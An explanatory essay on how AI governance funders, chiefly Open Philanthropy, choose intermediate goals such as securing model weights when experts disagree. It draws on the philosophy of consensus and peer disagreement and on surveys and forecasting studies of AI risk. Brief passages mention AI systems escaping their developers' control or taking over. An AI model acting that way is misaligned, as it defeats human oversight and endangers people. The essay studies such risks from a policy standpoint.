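# Committing resources to intermediate AI governance goals without expert consensus

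## Intermediate goals and the problem of choosing among them

AI governance is the body of norms, laws, policies and institutions that shapes how artificial intelligence affects society. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), Luke Muehlhauser, who led the AI governance programme at the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used a similar definition that explicitly included institutions other than governments. It covers a company's rule about testing a model before release as well as an export control on computer chips. LawAI's literature review *Advanced AI governance* adds that governance should help the world choose what role advanced AI will have in its future and get through the transition. Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025, kept this work separate from its grants for AI alignment, the technical problem of building systems that reliably do what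 their designers want.

The programme focused on transformative AI, which Muehlhauser defined as software that affects the world's trajectory at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. This is a much larger effect than people usually mean by "transformative technology", but the definition doesn't require superintelligence or any particular design. In Muehlhauser's example, a few narrow AI systems would qualify if they automated key parts of nuclear command in the United States and Russia and this led to an unintended large-scale nuclear war, which he hoped was very unlikely.

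Many of the early writers on the subject are longtermists, who hold that improving the very long-run future is among the most important things anyone can do now. The outcomes that matter most to them are existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

### From the final aim to a single intervention

Funders cannot make grants directly to "good outcomes from transformative AI", so they have to choose something more specific, usually called an intermediate goal. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which the think tank Rethink Priorities ran in late 2022 on a commission from Open Philanthropy, defined this as a goal for reducing extreme AI risk that is more specific and actionable than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less so than a particular intervention. It gave developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines and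 improving literacy rates in Sub-Saharan Africa as comparable goals in global health and development. Either goal greatly narrows a charity's search, though the charity must still decide which laboratory or school to fund.

Most of what follows uses one AI example, preventing the theft of model weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they encode its abilities. Someone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it.

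Convergence Analysis' *AI governance needs a theory of victory* calls the final aim "existential security", a state in which existential risk from AI is negligible. The next level down is a theory of victory, which Rethink Priorities defined as a high-level plan for how humanity could plausibly manage transformative AI and get lasting good outcomes. These plans differ a lot. *Analysis of global AI governance strategies* compares cooperative development of the technology, a strategic advantage for one side, and a global moratorium. Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues distinguish nine such plans in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*.

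Suppose the theory of victory is that a careful coalition of states gets ahead in AI and spends its lead on making the technology safe. The lead lasts only as long as rivals can't steal the coalition's best models, so "secure the weights" becomes an intermediate goal. Interventions are the specific actions that serve this goal. RAND (2024), the American policy research organisation, urged AI companies to gather all copies of their weights onto a few monitored systems and give fewer people access. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 security controls against organised cybercrime and insiders. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes buildings designed from the start to keep trained models from the most capable states, with one-way data links. Philanthropic gifts helped pay for both 2026 studies, so donors can contribute to interventions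 too.

### Why the middle rung is hard to choose

People rarely disagree about the final aim, and an engineer can check whether a company has installed a given control. Intermediate goals are harder to judge, because endorsing one means predicting a long chain of effects on who builds advanced AI, how carefully they build it, how their rivals respond, and what happens to everyone else as a result. A malaria funder makes predictions too, but it can count cases a few years later and change course. Nobody has been through a transition to transformative AI and can report which policies helped.

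Convergence Analysis argued in another post that neither expertise in AI nor forecasting methods yield reliable predictions, so the field lacks the clarity to choose between intermediate options. The post argues for scenario planning as a complement to forecasting, so Convergence Analysis may judge forecasting more harshly than a neutral party would. Still, the problem is an old one, and LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* connects it with the Collingridge dilemma, which is that early in a technology's life, people often don't yet understand its effects and limits well enough to regulate it properly.

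The same review describes how the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" in the 1990s, initially setting the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. As chips improved, officials had to revise the threshold six times within a decade, while the controls did less and less to stop adversaries from getting the computing power they needed. The officials had a clear objective and the legal means to pursue it, but they wrongly assumed that a fixed number would remain a good proxy for what they cared about.

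AI governance also involves uncertainty about fundamental questions, each of which affects the value of many goals. In 2021, Muehlhauser named three on which he found very little consensus, even among people who had worked on the subject for years.

- Is existential risk from AI lower if AI progress is faster, or if it is slower?
- Could a broadly superhuman AI system of the "prosaic" sort, built by extending existing methods without any basic new insight, be robustly aligned with human values at all?
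- By what paths is AI most likely to lead to existential catastrophe, or to its opposite, an extraordinarily good turn of events?

Each of them affects how much securing weights would help in the earlier example. If the most likely catastrophe begins with a hostile state running a stolen model, securing weights addresses much of the problem. If it begins with a model that the company that trained it can't control, protection against theft helps much less. And if nobody can align such systems, the only safe thing a careful coalition can do with a well-guarded lead is stop development. *Analysis of global AI governance strategies* reaches a compatible result by comparing whole plans. It favours cooperative development when timelines are long and alignment is easy, and finds that a moratorium may become necessary when alignment is very hard or time is extremely short.

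A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view on a larger dispute. According to Delaney and colleagues, a person's views on the cruxes determine which strategic vision they favour, and that vision informs their choice of policy objectives. People who disagree about a goal may therefore be disagreeing about a crux they haven't mentioned.

### What Open Philanthropy did in the meantime

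Muehlhauser began his 2020 post with a success from another field. As the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on nuclear proliferation. Its report, by Ash Carter and others, reached Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced legislation within the year to help former Soviet states dismantle and secure their arsenals. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Open Philanthropy offered this only as an example of how much technology governance can achieve, and said that AI risks need not resemble loose warheads. A more important difference here is that the intermediate goal was obvious in 1991, when hardly anyone in Washington doubted that the warheads should be secured. A foundation could commission an equally good report on AI without knowing what the report should recommend.

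Muehlhauser wrote that tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or might increase it by shifting the advantage to states with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. He also wrote that broadly faster AI development might help, because economic growth makes politics less of a fight over fixed shares, or might hurt, because it leaves less time to develop and test safeguards. He called this uncertainty about whether achieving a goal would do good or harm "sign uncertainty". It often pushed a goal below Open Philanthropy's funding bar, the minimum expected benefit per dollar it required to make a grant. He added in a note that Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of goals it thought would improve the outcome, because its expectations about their effects were still changing a great deal.

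That was an awkward position for an organisation with a great deal of money to give away. In 2021 Muehlhauser described three bottlenecks that had kept the programme from spending as fast as it wished:

1. There were very few longtermists, by his estimate a few thousand in the world, and fewer still with the skills and interest for AI governance.
2. Open Philanthropy lacked the strategic clarity and the forecasting ability to know which intermediate goals would repay the money, or even do more good than harm.
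3. It was difficult to define research projects that would clarify the choice of goals if the people doing the research weren't themselves thinking as longtermists.

These shortages make each other worse. A funder short of people who share its motives can hire people who don't, as foundations often do, but only if it can give them a worthwhile goal. Open Philanthropy had few such goals. It could have paid outsiders to find more, but the research was hard to specify for anyone who didn't already share its perspective on the problem. More money alone would not fix this, which is why Muehlhauser treated the lack of strategic clarity as a practical obstacle to grantmaking as well as an intellectual problem.

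Strategic clarity here means understanding enough to tell which intermediate goals are worth pursuing. Expert consensus means broad agreement among informed people on a question or goal, whatever their reasons. Under these definitions, either can exist without the other.

Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy said it favoured four kinds of grant. The first funded research on how AI might develop and which goals would help, for example at GovAI, a research centre then at Oxford. The second supported research and advocacy for the few goals it had come to believe would help, chiefly better methods for gaining high assurance that an advanced AI system is safe and secure, and wider awareness of how hard such assurance is to get. The third funded scholarships and career advice to build the field. The fourth paid for training and advice for governments and companies, through grantees such as CSET, a research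 centre at Georgetown University, and the Wilson Center in Washington.

Only the advocacy grants required Open Philanthropy to back a particular intermediate goal. The rest paid for knowledge, training and access that might be useful whichever goals turned out to be right. This was a reasonable way to spend money under uncertainty, but it was hardly neutral, since people who gain training and influence will use them to promote some goals over others.

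### Three doubts about a goal

Muehlhauser's 2020 post contrasts two doubts, whether a goal is achievable and whether achieving it would be good. A third doubt, whether achieving it would matter much, came up in the discussion of his 2021 post. A reader proposed the seemingly safe goal of making sure that the people with influence over AI are equipped to decide well. Muehlhauser replied that there was no consensus even on this, and that in some cases the objection was more that the goal wouldn't be very important than that it was harmful. Someone who says "I'm not convinced" about an intermediate goal may have any of these three doubts. Each calls for different evidence, and the weights example shows how much the answers can differ.

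Whether a model's weights can be protected from theft depends on the thief and the budget. RAND judges its Level 3 controls, which are meant to stop criminals and insiders, feasible within six to 12 months. The most capable states are harder to stop. RAND estimated in 2024 that an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a model's software, while a top-tier state would have more than 80 percent. In *Expert Survey* (2025), specialists scored research areas for importance and tractability. They rated access control and the management of keys to the weights as highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. That budget might suit a foundation but is tiny for a leading AI company, so the rating is better evidence of what a donor can do than of what is possible.

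Even so, the companies have been slow. The Financial Times reported in 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that this assessment came from two unnamed people and that Reuters could not verify it. Anthropic's own risk report, published in August, is better evidence. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* says the company acknowledged there that its protections were not sufficient against nation-state hackers using advanced methods, and added that it didn't believe any leading developer had reached the required level.

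Perfect security for model weights would give only partial protection, because rivals can also benefit from stealing other things. A separate RAND study finds that algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, are far harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Rivals can also learn from a model without its weights through distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the prompts and answers of a stronger one. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that foreign buyers purchase logs of other people's conversations for this purpose, which makes the practice hard to stop. It also reports that the models observers suspect were made this way were not quite as capable as the leading American ones.

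Even a goal that looks very safe, such as better model security, could do harm. Delaney and colleagues find better cybersecurity at AI developers desirable in almost all of their nine visions. However, *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that winning a race to advanced AI isn't worth much if the loser can steal the winner's model, so better security makes winning more valuable and perhaps increases the incentive to race. The post claims only that this is plausible, and offers no evidence that any company or state reasons this way. RAND's work on regulating AI security raises the more ordinary concern that overly strict requirements could limit innovation, shut out small firms and hurt American competitiveness.

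Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official whom Gupta quotes, said that real protection against a state like China would mean cutting systems off from outside networks and limiting employees' access, steps that could also slow the development of AI models. Someone who thinks slower progress lowers the risk will count the slowdown in the goal's favour, while someone who thinks a slowdown at American companies mainly helps less careful competitors will count it against. Their disagreement is over the first of Muehlhauser's fundamental questions, not the engineering facts.

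The doubts also differ in their consequences for a funder who guesses wrong. A grant towards something impossible or unimportant wastes the money, but a grant towards something harmful also does damage, so a given chance of harm weighs more heavily on a decision than the same chance of achieving nothing. Ordinary ways of ranking projects can miss this. *Expert Survey* calculated the "promise" of a research area by multiplying importance by tractability, up to a maximum of 25. That may be good enough for comparing research topics, but it doesn't account for whether success would be desirable.

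If even securing a model's weights raises all three doubts, a funder who waits for a goal that raises none will probably never commit. Muehlhauser did not think Open Philanthropy had to wait for experts to agree, but he thought that in 2021 it understood too little to commit large sums to most of the proposed goals. This leaves open how much a funder must understand, and how many experts must agree, before it commits.

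## How expert consensus relates to strategic clarity

Muehlhauser's view of consensus appears in a footnote to his 2021 post. The note is one sentence long, but it contains three separate claims:

1. Open Philanthropy does not need expert consensus to feel it has enough strategic clarity to devote large amounts of time and money to particular intermediate goals.
2. Consensus and clarity are probably correlated.
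3. In longtermist AI governance, the lack of consensus reflects a lack of clarity that is hard to resolve empirically.

The note doesn't argue for any of them. The claim that Open Philanthropy can do without consensus is also weaker than it looks, because it concerns what the organisation needs to feel clear about its strategy, and funders can feel clear but be wrong. A more useful question is whether anyone can understand enough to choose well while other informed people disagree.

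### Clarity and consensus can come apart

A person can have strategic clarity before experts reach consensus, as a case from medicine shows. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers and dismissed a rival theory that blamed bacteria. Barry Marshall knew which treatment was worth pursuing well before his profession agreed with him. In 1984 he infected himself with the bacteria and then cured himself with antibiotics. He and his colleague Robin Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005. Muehlhauser later gave an example from AI governance, in which a series of studies of the semiconductor supply chain persuaded him of a set of policies that had no prior consensus behind them.

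However, Marshall is famous because he was right. The biologist Peter Duesberg was also sure that the majority was wrong when he denied that HIV causes AIDS, and the evidence is overwhelmingly against him. Marshall's case proves that clarity without consensus is possible, but a funder can't learn from it how often confident dissenters are right.

HIV is an obvious example of strategic clarity with expert consensus. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Miller points out that researchers, doctors and public health officials all base their work on the claim that the virus causes AIDS. A few dissenters remain, but he doesn't consider them a reason to deny that a consensus exists.

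Consensus without clarity is more worrying for a funder, because from outside it looks the same as consensus with clarity. The ulcer doctors shared an error for which Miller identifies several independent causes. An influential 1954 paper by a prominent scientist seemed to refute the bacterial theory. Accepted physiology suggested that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria. Drug companies had little reason to support a theory on which patients needed one course of antibiotics instead of years of antacids.

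Experts can also fake agreement. In 1956 leading American geneticists drafted a National Academy of Sciences report on atomic radiation that hid their major disagreements about safe doses. They worried that physicists would claim the subject if geneticists looked divided, and they thought the public coped badly with scientific uncertainty.

Funding and selection can produce agreement without anyone hiding anything. Miller imagines a consensus, supported by several kinds of study, that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. In the example, tobacco companies turn out to have paid for all the studies. Knowledge is then no longer the best explanation of why the scientists agree, even though the studies are the same. Open Philanthropy had no product to protect, but it funded research centres, scholarships and career advice in AI governance. If its grantees came to share its view of a goal,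 it would have to ask whether they had found independent support for that view or it had picked people likely to hold it.

Based on hundreds of hours of discussion with other veterans of AI governance, Muehlhauser had the impression that the field had neither strategic clarity nor expert consensus in 2021.

These cases support the claim that strategic clarity doesn't require consensus. In *The epistemic significance of consensus* (2003), Tucker similarly wrote of science that consensus is neither sufficient nor necessary for presuming that beliefs are knowledge. But the cases don't settle whether clarity and consensus are correlated, because all four combinations of having or lacking each can occur even if two of them are rare.

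### When agreement is evidence

There is a good general reason to expect consensus and clarity to be correlated. Christensen, in *Disagreement as Evidence*, notes that reliable methods of inquiry must tend to produce agreement, since people who can find the right answer will mostly find the same one. If a field argues for decades without converging, its members probably don't have a reliable way of answering the question. Muehlhauser's experience fits this pattern. He thought both consensus and clarity had been harder to reach in AI governance than in Open Philanthropy's biosecurity work, though that is one person's impression of two fields.

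The Condorcet jury theorem, named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician, makes the idea more exact. Suppose eleven judges must answer a yes-or-no question. Each has a 60 percent chance of being right, and their errors are independent, so that one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is right whenever at least six of them are, which has probability

P = Σ C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k), summed from k = 6 to k = 11, or about 0.75.

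Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right. So eleven mediocre judges together do noticeably better than any one of them, and with 101 such judges the majority would be right about 98 percent of the time. But if each judge is right only 40 percent of the time, perhaps because they share a misleading education, a majority of eleven is right only about 25 percent of the time, and adding more judges lowers that percentage further.

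A funder usually sees a particular split of opinion and wants to know how far to update on it. A judge who is right 60 percent of the time is 1.5 times as likely to endorse a true claim as a false one, so each endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.5, and each rejection divides them by 1.5. If ten independent judges split eight to two in favour, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5^6, or about 11. A funder who began at even odds should end up about 92 percent confident.

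Now suppose all ten experts based their opinions on the same argument in a widely read report. The eight who accept it then count as closer to one judge than eight, and the factor falls to about 1.5, which takes a funder from even odds to only 60 percent. If the two dissenters had instead each studied the question independently, they would count as two judges against one, and the eight-to-two majority would be slight evidence against the claim.

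The philosopher Alvin Goldman, whose work Miller discusses, makes the same point with the example of a guru whose thousand followers believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement deserves no more trust than the guru does. Goldman thinks a second person's agreement adds weight only if that person would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false. Someone who hears a claim and then examines it critically is partly independent of the person who made it, so the two don't need to be completely isolated from each other.

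Miller thinks even this relaxed standard leaves out the benefits of dependence. People who argue with each other often reach better-supported conclusions than they would alone, and large groups can divide up the work and rely on each other's results. Dependence is therefore often helpful when people check each other's conclusions, though it is harmful when they copy them. He also warns that it is far from clear in which real cases judges are independent and better than chance, or even how to find out.

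That warning applies strongly to AI governance. In 2021 the veterans of longtermist AI governance were few and talked to each other often, so there were fewer independent judgments than people. A scholarly book quoted by the blog Vridar (2025) gives a rough rule for when to trust a consensus. It is usually safe to trust the size of a consensus among hundreds of people spread across places, institutions and professions. When only a handful of people are competent to judge an esoteric question, they may well know the answer, but outsiders can't tell this from their agreement and have to follow the reasoning.

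### What a trustworthy consensus would look like

Tucker thought that agreement points to knowledge when it is uncoerced, the group is large, and no shared interest or bias could explain it. Miriam Solomon, another philosopher, had objected that different biases can push people towards the same conclusion, and Miller uses the ulcer case to defend her. Physiologists and drug companies doubted the bacterial theory for different reasons, and together they helped keep the wrong theory in place. Something similar could easily happen in AI policy. An investor who wants returns and an official who wants to stay ahead of China might both conclude that faster American progress is good, without either having studied how it affects the risk of catastrophe.

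Miller therefore proposes three conditions that make knowledge the best explanation of a consensus. All of them are matters of degree.

Social calibration means that the parties share standards of evidence and basic concepts, so that they are agreeing about the same thing. A counterexample is the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, where delegates agreed on a document whose key terms, such as "women's empowerment" and "family planning", could mean different things to different groups. "AI safety standards" could easily become such a term. One supporter might mean tests before release and another a limit on how large a model anyone may train. A funder who counted both as votes for one goal would overestimate the agreement.

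Apparent consilience of evidence means that varied kinds of evidence all seem to support the conclusion, and that nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it. Miller asks only for apparent consilience because scientists have no single accepted method for combining different kinds of evidence. If experts agreed that slower AI progress lowers existential risk, one would want support from, for example, the history of other technologies and experiments on AI systems. Agreement based on a single mathematical model of a race would not meet this condition.

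Social diversity means that the people who agree differ in their backgrounds, interests and sources of funding. This guards against both predictable biases, such as a tobacco company's, and biases nobody has thought of. A longtermist funder would find this condition difficult to meet, because the most informative agreement would come from people who aren't longtermists, and Muehlhauser had found it hard to define research for them.

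If a consensus fails these conditions, the view may still be true. Miller concludes only that the agreement adds nothing to the reasons the parties already have, which may be excellent. So a funder whose advisers all have the same background should read their arguments and discount the number who agree.

### What disagreement shows

If ten equally good, independent judges split five to five, the endorsements and rejections cancel out and the odds don't change. We also can't tell from the split whether nobody knows the answer or one judge does. The probability of an even split is about 25 percent if all ten are guessing, and exactly the same if one knows the answer for certain and the other nine are guessing.

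An even split among ten experts is strong evidence against the idea that most of them know the answer. If each had a 90 percent chance of being right, they would split evenly only about 0.15 percent of the time. Persistent disagreement among AI governance veterans is therefore good evidence that the field as a whole could not reliably answer its fundamental questions, which supports a large part of Muehlhauser's third claim.

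He also suspected that the field had even less consensus in 2021 than a few years earlier, and suggested in another footnote that this might be partly because there were more veterans, and hence more views. This partial explanation is plausible, because a growing field will contain more dissent even if nobody's understanding has got worse. If each expert has a 95 percent chance of accepting some claim, independently of the others, five experts will be unanimous about 77 percent of the time and twenty about 36 percent of the time. With a hundred experts, the chance of unanimity falls to 0.6 percent, although Miller calculates that the chance of at least ninety accepting the claim is still about 99 percent.

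An increase in the number of experts wouldn't by itself lower the expected share who agree. If that share fell as the field grew, one explanation is that the newcomers thought differently from the people already there. The earlier agreement would then have existed partly because the original group was small and its members were similar. Losing that agreement wouldn't make strategy any less clear, and might even be healthy.

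The least secure part of Muehlhauser's claim seems to be that the lack of clarity is hard to resolve. People who know the answer to a question can still fail to agree, because they misunderstand each other, are rivals, or communicate badly. Or perhaps nobody had tried hard enough to resolve it, as a reader of the 2021 post who had helped governments with long-term decisions objected. He had seen almost none of the basic steps he would expect, such as lists of plausible goals, scenario exercises or attempts to build consensus, and people at several research centres had told him nobody was doing this work.

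Muehlhauser said that few people were usually researching these strategic questions at any one time, but that a fair amount of research had been done in private over the years. It had usually failed to convince anyone who wasn't already sympathetic to its conclusions. That is some evidence that the questions are difficult. But outsiders can't inspect private work, so they can't tell whether good research failed to settle the questions or the research was thin. Rethink Priorities' survey of intermediate goals came only in late 2022, which suggests that the field still had some fairly basic work to do in 2021.

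### When equally informed people disagree

Suppose a funder has studied a goal for years and believes in it, but capable critics do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) describes a large debate about this situation. Most of the debate concerns epistemic peers, people who are about equally well placed to answer a question.

The standard example is a restaurant bill. Two friends who have been right equally often each work out their share in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Most people think both should become much less confident, and that neither should favour an answer just because it is their own. Philosophers who think this generalises to other disagreements between peers hold conciliatory views. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) defends a well-known version, on which one should give a peer's conclusions the same weight as one's own.

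Christensen explains the principle of Independence, which underlies many of these views. When I assess how far to trust someone who disagrees with me, I should not rely on the reasoning we disagree about. Otherwise, if I calculated $43 and my friend calculated $45, I could use my own answer to conclude that my friend is bad at arithmetic tonight. A funder breaks this rule if it discounts a critic mainly because the critic rejects the funder's favourite goal.

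Giving two opinions equal weight can justify more confidence than their average. In another of Christensen's examples, a doctor is 97 percent confident in a dosage and an equally qualified colleague independently arrives at 96 percent. The doctor should now be more than 97 percent confident, because two separate checks support the same dosage. The jury theorem uses the same arithmetic. If three teams with independent evidence each moved from even odds to 70 percent confidence that a goal would do good, a funder combining their evidence should be about 93 percent confident.

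Philosophers who hold steadfast views think it is often reasonable to keep a belief when a peer disagrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Kelly first argued that two peers' opinions cancel out and leave only their original evidence, so whoever judged that evidence correctly should keep believing what it supports. Kelly later accepted that a peer's opinion calls for some change in confidence, but he still denied that opinions alone determine what is reasonable to believe. He imagines two people whose evidence supports only 30 percent confidence in a hypothesis. Both misread it, one arriving at 70 percent and the other at 90, and they compromise on 80. It seems odd that learning each other's opinions could make 80 percent reasonable. A foundation whose staff settle disagreements by averaging their views could make the same mistake.

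Kelly's early view favours the person who reasoned well, but both parties think they did. Even if the view is correct about what someone ought to believe, it is of little practical help to a funder who can't tell whether it is the one that reasoned well. The gap between the camps may also be smaller than it looks, since Worsnip (2014), in *What Disagreement about Disagreement?*, argues that moderate versions of the two views converge.

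But a funder who has studied a question for longer than its critics may not be their peer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists time spent on the question, evidence, background knowledge, ability and freedom from bias among the things that make one person better placed than another to answer it. The Independence principle allows a funder to cite these advantages because they don't presuppose that its answer is correct. So Muehlhauser had a fair reason to weigh his own view more heavily than that of someone who had thought about AI governance for an afternoon.

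That doesn't help much against others who had also studied the subject for years. According to the encyclopedia, people who know the state of a long controversy usually can't honestly say that their side has studied the issue far more than the other. A funder is also subject to bias. Its staff have publicly defended earlier grants, and people who want its money have reason not to criticise it too harshly.

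Extra work does justify standing firm in a variation on the restaurant case. One friend works out the bill on paper, checks it by a second method, and confirms it several times with a calculator, always getting $43. The other friend seems to have been just as careful but announces $45. Many people think the first friend needn't change their mind. Christensen suggests a reason that respects Independence. Two clear-headed people who check so thoroughly almost never get different answers, so something strange must have happened, such as a joke or a lapse of attention. Each person can rule that out more easily for themselves than for someone else.

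The argument depends on a method that leads careful people to agree, which AI governance lacks. Careful people who have studied the same fundamental questions for years regularly reach different answers, so a critic's disagreement is no sign that anything unusual has happened. Two more years of study may give a funder better reasons, but they don't settle a question the way two more minutes with a calculator can settle a sum. A funder who wants to stand firm should be able to say what it learned in that time and why it would change its critics' minds.

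Elga gives another reason why conciliation might not apply. He imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and about many related moral and factual questions. If Ann sets all of these aside, she may have nothing left with which to judge how reliable Beth is. Disagreements about AI governance often extend to related questions too. People who disagree about whether slower progress raises the risk may well also disagree about how hard alignment is and how careful rival developers would be. But Christensen replies that Ann may know that Beth is honest, intelligent and familiar with the arguments, and that may be enough for some opinion of her reliability. Funders know at least this much about their more serious critics.

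The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one can suspend judgement about a claim but not about an action. A doctor whose colleagues are split between surgery and medication is in effect choosing against surgery while she deliberates. Funders have more options, because they can save the money or spend it on something else, but declining a grant is still a decision with consequences.

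Conciliation, or moving toward the view of an equally informed critic, can lower a funder's confidence without necessarily stopping the grant. If the funder thinks a goal has an 80 percent chance of doing good and the critic says 40 percent, splitting the difference gives 60 percent. That might be plenty for a cheap grant whose failure would only waste money, but far too low for a large one that could do serious damage. The unilateralist's curse gives a funder who can act alone another reason to take the critic seriously, because whoever most overestimates a project tends to be the one who goes ahead with it.

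Paying someone to develop a view is also different from believing it. Cocchiaro and Trpin (2025), in *The puzzle of scientific disagreement*, observe that scientists often hold fast to their views when their peers disagree. Conciliatory philosophers call this irrational, while philosophers of science often defend it as good for progress, as Marshall's stubbornness certainly was. A funder can pay stubborn researchers on both sides of a question while staying undecided itself, which is a good reason to support research when experts disagree. It is a much weaker reason to spend large sums getting one side's policy adopted, since that commits the funder to an answer.

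### Finding goals by reasoning and by polling

One might object that focusing on expert opinion is a distraction. On this view, people find good intermediate goals by starting from a desired outcome, such as surviving the arrival of advanced AI, and working backwards to what would have to happen first. They identify the main barriers, look up the available options, and try hard to find flaws in their own proposals. The most valuable result would be a goal or obstacle that nobody had noticed, which a survey can't produce by averaging ratings of known goals. People who hold this view can still grant that surveys are useful for letting everyone see what everyone else thinks.

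Much of this is right, since polling gastroenterologists in 1970 would not have revealed the cause of ulcers. Steve Fuller, whom Miller discusses, gives another reason to distrust agreement in polls. Respondents may interpret the same question differently, and a pollster can change the amount of agreement by rewording it. Fuller calls such agreement accidental because respondents may hold the same view for unrelated reasons.

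Errors compound when reasoning backwards from a goal. If a plan depends on five steps and each has an independent 80 percent chance of being right, the whole plan has only about a 33 percent chance. The person who built the plan will look for weak steps but can only test the objections they think of. Miller similarly argues that a central difficulty in science is failing to think of alternative explanations, and that a more diverse group considers more of them. For example, someone working backwards from "keep the weights safe" could easily miss the worry that better model security might encourage racing, and only one other person needs to raise it for them to consider it.

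Polls are most useful to a funder when they ask for reasons and suggestions as well as ratings. A low average rating doesn't show why respondents doubt a goal, but their comments can. Comments also partly address the problem of correlated judgement. If eight respondents repeat an objection from the same report, the funder can treat it as one objection and test it without deciding how many independent judgements the eight represent.

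## What experts disagree about, and how far discussion narrows it

Rethink Priorities invited 229 people it considered knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance to take a survey in October and November 2022, and 107 (47 percent) responded. They described their theory of victory, said how they would feel about money going to each of 53 possible intermediate goals, and proposed goals missing from the list. They also estimated the risk of existential catastrophe from AI and the date transformative AI would arrive.

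Open Philanthropy commissioned the survey, so questions about money make sense. The results are hard to discuss in public because Rethink Priorities required readers of the summary to follow a policy on sharing its contents, though it expected to approve every request for access. Muehlhauser drew on the results in 2023, but the public description includes only what the respondents rated, not the ratings they gave.

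The survey also came before ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. A co-author at Rethink Priorities later regretted this timing. Events since then had created new policy opportunities, so the co-author expected readers to notice some odd omissions.

A single survey can't show whether people would still disagree after hearing each other's arguments. If discussion reliably led experts to agree, a funder could pay for the discussion first and choose its goals afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tested whether discussion narrows disagreement about AI risk.

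### Two months of structured argument

The Institute's first attempt was a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. Specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions) forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, against 0.38 percent for the median superforecaster. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that four months of discussion didn't materially change either side's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

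Some readers thought the tournament wasn't a fair test of the arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the case that AI might cause human extinction before, and that they couldn't absorb it in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions.

So in April and May 2023 the Institute ran a smaller, more intensive study of AI alone. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together, often under neutral moderators, to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) gives the full account, and *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025.

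The organisers recruited eleven sceptics and eleven "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had each given AI less than a 1 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100 in the earlier tournament, and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10 percent. Open Philanthropy paid for the study, and its staff recommended or approved the concerned experts. The forecasts therefore show how people at opposite ends of the debate think, and shouldn't be read as estimates of what AI experts in general believe.

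The study counted an outcome as an existential catastrophe only if humanity goes extinct or if, for at least a million years, the world's population stays below one million or its annual economic output stays below $1 trillion. A future in which AI systems rule over several billion miserable people wouldn't count.

The sceptics began by reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, and other material on AI risk. Most of the argument took place on a private online forum, where moderators opened threads on the main disagreements and stepped in when people became combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. Most of the sceptics attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British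 government research agency. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10 percent, and the median concerned participant put it at 25 percent. Two months later the medians were 0.12 percent and 20 percent. The concerned group's median had gone from 250 times the sceptics' to about 170 times.

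Even this modest convergence owed little to the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because governments and the public were responding to the newly released GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, another had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI "takeover" that people survive, and the last gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. Their average forecast fell from 0.54 to 0.46 percent, although their median rose slightly. The study also had no comparison group of similar people who followed the same news without taking part, so it can't show exactly how much the discussion contributed.

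Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason the two groups disagree. When the organisers asked participants for the best arguments on each side, the concerned participants and the sceptics each gave an account of the other's case that closely matched what the other group wrote. Rosenberg and colleagues treat this only as moderate evidence. Some participants still complained that the other group misunderstood them, and summarising an argument may require less understanding than judging it.

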